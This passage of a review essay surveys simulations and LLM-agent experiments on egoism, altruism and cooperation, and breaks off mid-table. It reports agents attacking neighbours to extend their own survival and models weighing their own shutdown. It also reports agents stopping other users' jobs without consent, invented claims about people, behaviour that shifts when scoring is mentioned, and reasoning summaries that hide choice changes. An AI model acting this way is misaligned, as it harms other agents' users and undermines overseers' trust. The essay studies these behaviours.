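Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups of AI assistants may need institutions to support cooperation. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares several such institutions in a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Ng and Shen prompted each agent to maximise its own utility, "not the group's welfare, not market health, not fairness".

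Each agent could make one of three goods, losing 1 point for each unit it made. It gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods, so it had to trade. But it could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen gradually added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

| Rule added to free communication | Average points per honest agent over 200 rounds |
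|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 1,352 |
| Outside regulator with fines | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints procedure | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

With mediation, two traders could hand their exchange to a neutral program that made cheating impossible. The egoists had reason to use it because it was free and protected them. Punishment worked badly because only the punisher gave up payoff to carry it out, while everyone shared the benefit.

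The egoists also traded profitably without any formal rule, probably because they could remember who had cheated them. Four of the seven rules left them worse off than having no rule, though each result comes from one run. In a later test, Ng and Shen replaced the fixed cheats with agents instructed to sabotage the market, and the first version of that instruction raised honest agents' scores by 14%. They think the saboteurs accidentally gave others more opportunities to trade. Chance could also explain a change of this size, and if it does, the 15% gap between the top two rules may be due to chance too.

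Ng and Shen suggest adding group-welfare instructions to mediation as a next step, but they did not test this. Such instructions should make the mediator less necessary among honest agents, because cheating a partner does not benefit the group. The instructions would probably help most with behavior that rules cannot control, such as the hidden effort in Huang and colleagues' games.

### Fine-tuning with moral rewards

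Fine-tuning can give a model a moral objective that doesn't depend on a prompt. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using utilitarian and duty-based rewards like those in their earlier work with simpler learners. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned earlier.

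Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player, two-move games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but the utilitarian model kept cooperating even where this reduced the pair's total payoff. That is a failure by the model's own objective, and the training game helps explain it (own analysis). In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating raises the total whatever the partner does, so a model can earn the highest utilitarian reward by learning always to cooperate, without comparing payoffs.

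*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned anything general. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it. The first objection seems more serious, because a model could give good reasons for cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma and still cooperate when those reasons no longer apply.

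### Checking which objective an agent has

The giving rule, (1 − s)b > s·c, suggests a better test: keep the cost the same, change the benefit and see when the agent's choice changes. If helping costs 10 points, agents with different objectives should choose as follows:

| Effect on the other agent | Egoist (s = 1) | Mostly selfish (s = 0.75) | Utilitarian (s = 0.5) | Pure altruist (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
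| Gains 40 | Refuse | Help | Help | Help |
| Gains 20 | Refuse | Refuse | Help | Help |
| Gains 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Help |
| Loses 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The last row, in which "help" harms the recipient, distinguishes a pure altruist from an agent that has only learned to choose whichever option sounds cooperative. For the other agents, the benefit at which they start to help gives an estimate of s. For example, if an agent starts to help when the benefit reaches 30, its s is 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75.

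The test should use a single round with a partner that cannot return the favour, because otherwise an egoist might help for selfish reasons. The options need neutral names, since a model may recognise a famous game, and their order should vary, since a model may tend to choose whichever comes first. Each case also needs many repetitions because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

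*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) provides data for a similar check. It fine-tuned one agent to be "rational" and another to be "moral", then varied the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first and the other responds. The table shows what the moral agent did when it moved second. We calculated the costs and benefits from the payoffs.

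| Game | Cost and benefit of cooperating with a cooperator | How often it did so | Cost and benefit of cooperating with a defector | How often it did so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 and 35 | 32% | 5 and 75 | 38% |
| 2 | 35 and 45 | 100% | 10 and 70 | 0% |
| 3 | 15 and 45 | 100% | 5 and 55 | 0% |
| 4 | 25 and 55 | 100% | 15 and 65 | 0% |

The moral agent's behaviour is closer to reciprocity than to any fixed weight on the other player's payoff. With cooperators, it acted roughly as a utilitarian would, always cooperating when the benefit exceeded the cost and usually refusing when it did not. But in the last three games it never cooperated with a defector, even when giving up 5 points would have brought the other player 55, whereas a utilitarian would have cooperated every time.

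The rational agent always defected when it moved second, as an egoist should, but always cooperated when it moved first. It expected about half of its partners to cooperate if it cooperated, and almost as many if it defected. Given those beliefs, defecting would have earned it more in all four games (own calculation), so it did not act as an egoist when it moved first.

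## Language-model agents given no doctrine

Most people who use a language-model agent give it a task, such as booking an appointment, and say nothing about egoism or altruism. The agent's behaviour toward others then depends on its training, the situation and the wording of the prompt. Several recent studies tested agents without assigning them a selfish or altruistic character. But few removed every hint about goals, and a single sentence could change the results a lot.

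### When doing right costs something

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. Its framework, MoralSim, gives agents no explicit goal. Some agents read a neutral description of the game. Others read a business story in which cooperating meant reporting earnings honestly to a partner, respecting users' privacy or making a cleaning product without harming the environment. Each partner was a program that always cooperated or always defected, so defecting always earned the agent more. In half of the set-ups, an agent that earned too little was eliminated.

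The table shows how much six of the models cooperated. Each figure is the average of two shares, the share of cooperative moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the share of money contributed in the public goods game.

| Model | Neutral description | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
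| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

With the neutral description, all nine models acted more like egoists than altruists. The moral stories made all nine more cooperative, but the threat of elimination made them less cooperative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated much less with defectors, whereas a pure altruist would cooperate with anyone who benefited from it.

The extra cooperation need not come from concern for the other player. In the privacy story, two companies split new users evenly if both respect privacy, while a company that violates it alone gets 75% of them. With 100 new users, a company that respects privacy when its rival also does so gives up 25 users to that rival (own calculation). Respecting privacy protects the users, whose welfare appears in neither company's payoff. An agent might cooperate because it cares about the users, because it follows a rule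 about privacy, or because the story makes the expected answer obvious.

Models generally cooperated most in the story about a contract, where only the partner would suffer, and least in the one about privacy. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the contract story describes business partners, while the other two describe competitors.

### Choosing where to live

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 agents choose among nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 agents each. An agent's satisfaction peaked at 1 when its neighbourhood was half full. It was 0.9 at 60% full but only 0.8 at 40%, so agents had a selfish reason to leave emptier neighbourhoods for more crowded ones. Total satisfaction was highest with 25 agents in every neighbourhood.

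All the agents in a run used the same model. In the table, an altruistic move raises the group's total without benefiting the mover, and an egoistic one lowers the total without harming the mover.

| Model | Altruistic moves | Egoistic moves | Share of best total | Share of best total with a message board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 14.5% | 86% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 54.5% | 86% | 86% |
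| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "Adaptive Egoists" and the last three "Altruistic Optimizers". The second name seems too strong. In one example, a DeepSeek-R1 agent gave up 0.02 points of satisfaction so the others could gain 1.42. Any agent with s below about 0.99 would do the same (own calculation), so the choice doesn't show whether the agent is altruistic, utilitarian or even mostly selfish. The name "Utilitarian Optimizers", which the paper uses in its conclusion, fits better.

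The evidence better supports the first name. An o1-mini agent took an extra 0.02 points even though this left the others 1.46 points worse off, which an agent would do only if its s were above about 0.99. However, the percentages may be based on few moves. Gemini's 53.8%, for example, could be 7 moves out of 13.

The prompt also encouraged agents to care about the group. It included the formula for the collective reward and a request to explain their choice "considering both your personal reward and the system's collective reward". The models divided the same way when that request was removed, but the formula was still in the prompt. We therefore can't tell whether the second group would have cared about the collective reward if the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

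Li and colleagues argue that egoistic agents learned to be more altruistic through the message board. The most popular message among o1-mini agents urged everyone to keep the neighbourhoods balanced by staying put. But o1-mini did just as well without the board when prompted to consider how others would react to its moves. Better foresight could therefore explain its improvement just as well as a new social norm.

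### Killing and sharing to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) told agents in a world inspired by Sugarscape how to move, eat, reproduce, share and kill, but gave them no goal. When food was available, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked one another. The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food.

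| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The other three models, GPT-4.1 and two smaller GPT models, neither attacked nor shared. An agent that stayed still used 1 unit per step, so killing its neighbour could extend its life from about 20 steps to 40 while shortening the victim's by about 20 (own calculation). Attacking therefore put the agent's own survival first without increasing the total time lived.

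Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models learn survival instincts from human writing. The results in the last column make a stable instinct less likely, because one sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game greatly reduced GPT-4o's attacks. But the percentages are consistent with only six trials per condition, and with so few, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time (own calculation).

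In another test, agents had to collect treasure, sometimes by crossing a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o attempted the task every time when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always attempted it. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also refuse if it expected to die before reaching it, so refusing does not necessarily show a wish to live.

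### Deciding who should leave

A shortage is a better test of self-sacrifice when one agent's departure could save the others. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used a fishery in which each of five agents needed 7 units of fish per round for 12 rounds. The agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law might limit catches, share out savings or permanently remove a member. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every main setting.

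When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with lawmaking lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest setting, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents. One in 40 groups with lawmaking avoided starvation there, and none did without it.

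The agents often proposed removing members but rarely agreed to it. Across all settings, 17% of proposals would have removed a member named in the preview, and only 1.6% of those passed. In the harshest setting, the agents named in such bills voted for them 6% of the time, and the agents who would have stayed voted for them 18% of the time. The agents mostly didn't act like egoists, who should welcome a peer's removal if it makes their own survival more likely, or like altruists, who should accept their own removal if it would save the others. Many of the bills were also poor, since 91 of the 118 would have removed at least two agents when a healthy lake could still feed four.

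Rehm then showed the models the same law each time, which removed a named agent, but varied the note added to the prompt. When there were too few fish for everyone, models given no note approved their own removal in 34% of cases. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. These notes come close to giving the agent a doctrine, so the 34% is the best estimate of what the models would do without one.

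Approval also depended on how a law's victim was presented. In a separate experiment, models approved a law 8% of the time when it would immediately remove a named agent, but 55% when removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview showed no victim. When models read a summary of the delayed law, about two-thirds of their written reasons mentioned the removal, so they had not simply overlooked it. Naming the future victim reduced approval by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter and by 5.5 if it was another agent.

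Giving the group 100 units of savings at the start raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Extended reasoning produced the same survival rate, but every successful group in that condition removed members. As with the basic income in Sugarscape, extra resources reduced the pressure on agents to harm one another.

### Defection in a single round and four ways to prevent it

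Studies of recent models in single-round dilemmas paint a more selfish picture. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and two other dilemmas:

- In the **Trust Game**, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
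- In the **Traveler's Dilemma**, each player names a price and gains by slightly undercutting the other.

Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. All the recent models almost always defected, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The defection shows that the models followed the egoist objective they were given, but it doesn't show what they would have done without it.

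The study's main question was whether changing the rules could make cooperation worthwhile for such agents. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Four changes can each make cooperation a sensible choice for an egoist:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never again, always cooperating brings 10 points on average and always defecting brings 7 (own calculation).
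- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see one another's past moves, so a defection may put off future partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them. Suppose it cooperates only if both players use it. An egoist can then safely use it, because a partner who stays out can't exploit it.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector must pay its partner 2, cooperating always brings 2 and defecting always brings 1 (own example).

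The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated users switched to whichever models earned more.

| Rule | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' histories | 0.23 | not tested |
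| Reputation, with partners' histories only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any of these rules, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation. The models cooperated for selfish reasons, and in their written reasoning they most often referred to their own payoff and to equilibrium play.

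Reputation worked badly, although in theory it can also support cooperation. Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators may be easier to understand because they make the consequences of a choice explicit, whereas reputation requires a player to interpret a partner's history. Tewolde cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each rule, so other versions could change the ranking.

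### Cooperation that helps nobody

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) found much more cooperation in five other models. It reports 3,950 games in which six players, each with 40 units, could contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, the players risked losing whatever they had kept, with a probability ranging from zero to one. An equal share of the target was 20 units each.

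Four of the models paid about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. This makes sense for an egoist when the risk is high and the group needs its payment to reach the target. At a risk of 90%, paying 20 and reaching the target leaves an agent with 20, while paying nothing and missing it leaves 4 on average. At a risk of 10%, paying nothing and missing the target leaves 36 on average, so the whole group would do better that way.

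The results at zero risk are more revealing because the pool then protects nothing. A payment costs the player money and helps nobody, so an egoist, a utilitarian and a pure altruist all have no reason to pay. The table shows the average amount each player paid, first with the original prompt and then with a neutral one that also stated that only the player's own cash mattered.

| Model | Original prompt, zero risk | Selfish goal stated, zero risk | Selfish goal stated, 90% risk |
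|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target, but it never gave players a goal. Neutral wording alone made little difference. Once the prompt stated the goal, three models that had paid at zero risk stopped paying or paid much less.

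This helps explain why Tewolde and colleagues found so little cooperation, since they always gave the agents an explicit selfish goal. The games also differed. Defecting in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is best for an egoist whatever its partner does, whereas a high risk of collective loss can make paying worthwhile. Differences between models matter too. At zero risk, GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, while Grok paid almost everything it had.

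Agents may still defect when they aren't given a selfish goal. MoralSim's agents had no stated goal and mostly defected when there was no moral story. A model's behaviour can also change greatly with the setting. GPT-4o was among the most cooperative models in MoralSim's moral stories and in *CoopEval*, but it was the most likely to kill its neighbour in Masumori and Ikegami's test.

Habit seems a better explanation than altruism for much of the giving in the collective-risk game. Claude Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly when asked which strategy earned more on average, yet they hardly changed how much they contributed. Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the result was certain.

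This habit could also be fragile. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target, but when Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen player with five Gemini players, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

### Testing whether an agent cares about others

Even an egoist helps others when it expects enough in return. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose four ways to separate such helping from concern for others as an end:

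1. **Change the reward for cooperating.** The experimenter tells the agent either that future partners will see its choice or that its partner won't learn of it. If the agent gives more when others can see, some of its cooperation is a means to an end.
2. **Use a gift with little future value.** Money could help a partner return the favour. A more enjoyable task is less useful for that, so giving one up is stronger evidence of concern.
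3. **Change the partner's description but not its usefulness.** If this changes how much the agent gives, concern for the partner must play a part. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive.
4. **Change the partner's usefulness.** If the agent gives just as much, it probably isn't helping for its own benefit. If its giving changes, either motive could be responsible.

Each test relies on an assumption, for example that visibility changes the expected return but not how much the agent cares. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several tests.

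The experimenters tried these methods on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each agent earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits per round to keep running. Under the rules, an agent would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. Each agent chose between packages that gave different credits or tasks to itself and a partner.

Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a partner described as its "continuation", but almost never when the word was "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical, so by the third test, Sol acted as if it cared about a partner that seemed close to itself. It also gave more when its choices were public, which suggests it was partly protecting its reputation. GLM showed a similar mixture of motives.

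Fable valued nearly every partner's credits as much as its own, and making its choices public changed little. This is good evidence of concern for others within the experiment. But an equal exchange rate corresponds to s = 0.5 by this report's conversion, so Fable looks like a utilitarian rather than a pure altruist. Fable was also more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner spent its spare credits on video games.

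Fable was less even-handed when the prompt said that the experiment would score models by their average credits over many runs, and it valued credits for its own copies more than those for other agents. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' dispositions can change dramatically with the framing, so these results may not carry over to other tasks. An agent's explanation isn't a reliable guide to its dispositions either, because some of the changes in Sol's choices hardly appeared in summaries of its reasoning.

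### When each agent serves a different person

Many agents act for a user, and loyalty to a user is neither egoism nor altruism. Suppose Ann and Ben share enough computing time for only one job, worth 10 to Ann or 4 to Ben. Ben's agent might start his job even though it gains nothing itself. It looks altruistic to Ben but egoistic to Ann, because it considers only Ben's interests. A utilitarian agent would let Ann's job run because it is worth more.

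In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served all users with teams of agents that each served one user. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing the machines that test code before a release, patients competing for urgent appointments, and groups arranging shared meals or trips. The table gives results for two models when the agents in a team could communicate.

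| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did. Communication was essential for the computing budget, where Opus 5 teams that couldn't talk achieved only 7% of the best value. But at the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still share information through patients' notes.

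#### Losses without selfish aims

Much of the teams' loss came from inaction rather than from competition between loyal agents. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Too much loyalty can't explain this, because an agent that never acts fails its own user as well as the other agents' users.

The GPT and Qwen agents acted aggressively. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, which Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Taking another user's resources may be unfair, but it can raise the total if the resources go to a more valuable job.

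At the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but did not use it. When patients gave their details over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the important facts in 80% of the cases where the team missed an urgent patient. Sonnet 5 agents often offered the waitlist or self-care advice when they should have booked a same-day appointment.

In the meal and travel setting, messages often arrived too late. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but it had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Agents also overrode other users' requests in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of runs, and more than half of the Claude teams' runs contained invented claims about people. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that either behaviour caused the poor results. An AI judge identified the invented claims, and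 they did not check its judgments against those of humans.

#### What helped the teams

The best remedy differed between settings. For the computing budget, the researchers added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. The leader therefore had a roughly utilitarian task, while the other agents still served their own users. With this leader, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In the software setting, a leader that announced which change to drop raised both models to 97% of the best possible value.

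In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave agents clearer procedures, telling them to insist on same-day appointments for urgent patients, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions didn't change whom the agents served, but they raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators' rates.

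For meals and trips, the researchers reran cases in which the team had failed to honour a request. Trying again with no changes succeeded in 46% of the Opus 5 cases, and letting only a leader place the order succeeded in 47%. The success rate rose to 73% when software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages.

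## Can a simulation test an ethical doctrine?

Kremer-Herman and Gupta conclude from their Sugarscape experiments that we are right to teach children not to be greedy, at least "on a societal scale". They add that they are not claiming utilitarianism is the best ethical theory, although no utilitarian society in their study died out. Their caution seems right, because a simulation can show what happens when agents follow a doctrine, but concluding what anyone ought to do requires a further argument.

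### What simulations add to philosophical argument

Philosophers often test ideas by imagining a society. Kant, for example, asked what would happen if everyone broke promises whenever it suited them. People may judge that such a world would be bad, or they may predict that promising would disappear because nobody would believe a promise. *The computational philosophy* (Mayo-Wilson and Zollman, 2021) draws this distinction and argues that simulations are better than imagination at making such predictions, because a society has too many interacting people for anyone to follow in their head. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, agents move only if fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own type, yet they end up in neighbourhoods where, on average, three-quarters of their neighbours are of their own type.

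Simulations also allow trials that would be cruel or impossible with people, such as founding a hundred societies of egoists to see how many survive. Cardoso and Pereira, in *Simulation as a Method of Ethics*, add that a program is easier for other people to evaluate than a thought experiment.

Writing a doctrine as code can expose assumptions that are easy to miss in prose. Lasquety-Reyes (2023), in *Computer Simulations of Ethics*, suggests that before acting, a Kantian agent could simulate a world where everyone did the same, and refuse to act if that world was unsustainable or unbalanced. A balanced world might be one where every agent has at least 1% of the wealth and none has more than 10%. No society of more than 100 agents could meet the 1% minimum (own calculation), so an agent in a Sugarscape society of 250 would have to refuse every action.

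Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) perhaps contains the first simulation to address a philosophical theory of ethics. According to Lasquety-Reyes, Danielson used a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves after the other. Gauthier's conditional cooperator did better than players that simply maximised their own payoff, as Gauthier had argued. But a "reciprocal co-operator" did better still in a varied population. It cooperates only if this is necessary and sufficient to make the other player cooperate, so it exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless. With the usual payoffs, it would get 5 points from such a partner, while Gauthier's agent would get 3 (own example). This is a problem for Gauthier because he argues that agents should become conditional cooperators for their own benefit.

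A simulation can also surprise its programmer. Gonzalez-Capizi simulated a population of ethical egoists and predicted that if any moral theory failed to sustain a society, it would be egoism. The population fell at first but recovered, and the agents' average trustworthiness rose steadily. Resources had little effect on the agents' energy, which may be one reason the result was so different from Sugarscape's.

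In *Evolving Ethics* (2010), Mascaro and colleagues used simulations to judge whether particular kinds of act are ethical. According to Lasquety-Reyes, they built a world of agents that eat, reproduce and pass on traits, ran it with and without an act such as suicide or abortion, and compared the population's total health. They found that suicide and abortion can be ethical when food is extremely scarce, but that rape never is.

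Mayo-Wilson and Zollman, by contrast, write that "No simulation will tell us whether abortion is moral." The two positions are easier to reconcile if we read the results of *Evolving Ethics* as conditional. Those results show what act utilitarianism would recommend if health were the right measure of utility and the programmers had chosen the right numbers. The programmers set the victim's loss from rape at 70 units and the attacker's gain at 5, so the verdict depends heavily on those figures. Mascaro and colleagues tell critics who find their simulations too simple to "go forth and simulate better!" Better simulations could improve the numbers but could not show that utilitarianism is true.

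### From a bad outcome to a false doctrine

In Kremer-Herman and Gupta's study, 62% of egoist societies died out. To conclude that ethical egoism is false, we would need an argument like this:

1. When everyone follows ethical egoism, society usually collapses.
2. The collapse of society is bad.
3. A correct moral doctrine does not produce bad results when everyone follows it.
4. Ethical egoism is therefore not a correct moral doctrine.

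The simulation supports only the first premise, and only for one simulated world. Few people would dispute the second. A defender of egoism can reject the third, because egoism requires each agent to do what is best for itself and doesn't imply that the group will do well. An egoistic agent that dies in the collapse has fared badly, but it acted wrongly by its own standard only if it could have done better while everyone else behaved as before. Comparing uniform societies can't show this, because it changes every agent's objective at once.

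Parfit thought that collective self-defeat counts against a morality but not against a theory of individual rationality, so the third premise threatens ethical egoism more than rational egoism. Even so, the premise needs a philosophical defence, which running the simulation with more seeds would not provide.

Simulations can still matter to the debate because all three doctrines judge acts by their consequences, and their defenders often rely on predictions. For example, some defenders of egoism expect fear of punishment to keep a well-informed egoist from harming others. A researcher could test this by varying how reliably harm is punished. If egoists kept harming one another at realistic levels of punishment, this defence would fail, although an egoist could still hold that each agent ought to serve its own interest.

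A simulation could also check whether a single act is right by a doctrine's own standard. Mascaro and colleagues considered splitting a run in two at the moment of an act, so that the act happens in only one copy. They rejected this as impractical, but Lasquety-Reyes thinks it would be more faithful to act utilitarianism than switching a whole kind of act on or off.

The same method would work for egoism and altruism (own suggestion). Suppose an agent shares its food in one copy of the simulation and keeps it in the other, and sharing eventually leaves the agent 4 units worse off and everyone else 6 units better off in total. Sharing would then be right according to utilitarianism and altruism but wrong according to egoism.

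### Measures that favour one doctrine

Kremer-Herman and Gupta classed a society as "better" if it ended with more agents than it started with, and as "worse" if it survived with the same number or fewer. A society that began and ended with 250 healthy, long-lived agents would therefore count as "worse". Measuring population also suits utilitarians, because it counts every agent equally and their objective gives weight to the food that keeps their neighbours alive. Egoists don't aim to keep their neighbours alive, so population is a poor measure of how well they meet their own objective.

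Average wealth would favour the egoists and altruists instead, but only because their poorest members died. Reporting several measures at least lets readers see how much a ranking depends on the choice of measure. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023) proposes this kind of scoring for simulations of elder care, with numbers for how well each run complies with a set of ethical values. We would still need an ethical argument to choose between measures, unless one doctrine did best on every measure that people seriously defend.

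### When a coded doctrine is a caricature

Digital Terraria Lab's *Simulations for Artificial Life and Machine Ethics* calls the lab's coded theories both "algorithmified approximations" and "faithfully translated". The first description seems safer. Every attack in Sugarscape succeeds, so a defender of egoism could object that its egoists show only what egoists do when violence is easy. A defender of altruism could object that a sensible altruist would eat to be able to help others later.

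To find out whether a simulation can test an ethical doctrine, programmers can code several versions of the doctrine. *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics* (Lasquety-Reyes, 2019) describes a simple and a complex way to code virtue. In the simple version, an agent might have a justice score of 75, which means that it cheats in about a quarter of its trades. Each honest trade raises the score by 1, and each dishonest one lowers it by 1. This rule reflects Aristotle's idea that people become just by acting justly. But it also means that agents that start well above 50 tend to become more and more honest, while those that start well below 50 tend to become more and more dishonest (own analysis).

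In the complex version, an agent has physical, emotional, cognitive and social components, so it can crave food and still restrain itself. Lasquety-Reyes prefers this version for virtue ethics because a single number leaves out the inner struggle. Simulating egoism and altruism requires less psychological detail, because both define right acts by their results. For these doctrines, it is more important to compare short-sighted agents with far-sighted ones, and worlds with and without punishment.

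A variant can also stop being a version of the doctrine. When Kremer-Herman and Jiang let agents adjust their selfishness, egoist societies survived much more often. But an agent whose selfishness (s) has fallen to 0.6 is no longer an egoist, so this result supports moderate selfishness rather than egoism.

### Using one theory to act and another to judge

In *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, Hegde, Agarwal and Rao separate the rule that guides an agent from the standards by which others judge it. Each agent has a level of ethics between 0 and 1. In 5% of its interactions, it gives a neighbour 20 units with a probability equal to that level, and otherwise steals 20. In the rest, it plays a Prisoner's Dilemma in which it can cooperate to any degree from 0 to 1.

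After each Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players revise their opinions of each other using two tests. An agent passes the virtue test if it cooperated more than halfway, and both agents pass the utilitarian test if their combined payoff was high enough. Only the virtue test applies to gifts and thefts, because moving 20 units from one agent to another doesn't change the combined payoff. Agents then cooperate less with agents their neighbours think badly of.

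Hegde and colleagues ran this society with 250 agents at five levels of ethics. The least ethical agents were richer at first but much poorer after 1,500 rounds.

Because the simulation separates how agents act from how they are judged, researchers can change one and keep the other fixed. When gifts improved an agent's reputation more than thefts damaged it, unethical agents had a strong incentive to become ethical. When thefts had the larger effect, unethical agents might become even less ethical for short-term gains.

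The separation also makes it easier to see which standard accounts for the disapproval. With the default settings, two players' total payoff is three times the sum of their levels of cooperation, and both pass the utilitarian test if that total is above 0. They therefore fail only if neither cooperates at all (own calculation). Even a complete defector passes if its partner cooperates slightly, so nearly all the disapproval comes from the virtue test.

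The ethical agents' success does not count against egoism either. News of each gift or theft reached 80% of the population, so a well-informed egoist would have had a good reason to give.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use language-model agents to study human societies. For this purpose, the agents need to behave as people do, which isn't necessary for studying how AI agents themselves will behave.

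*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open models with people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in networks of over 600 players. The models had the same payoffs and networks, and the prompt told them to maximise their own earnings. Cooperation varied widely between models, so the main comparison used the closest match, a version of Llama 4. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points.

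| Network | People: average | Model: average | People: spread | Model: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
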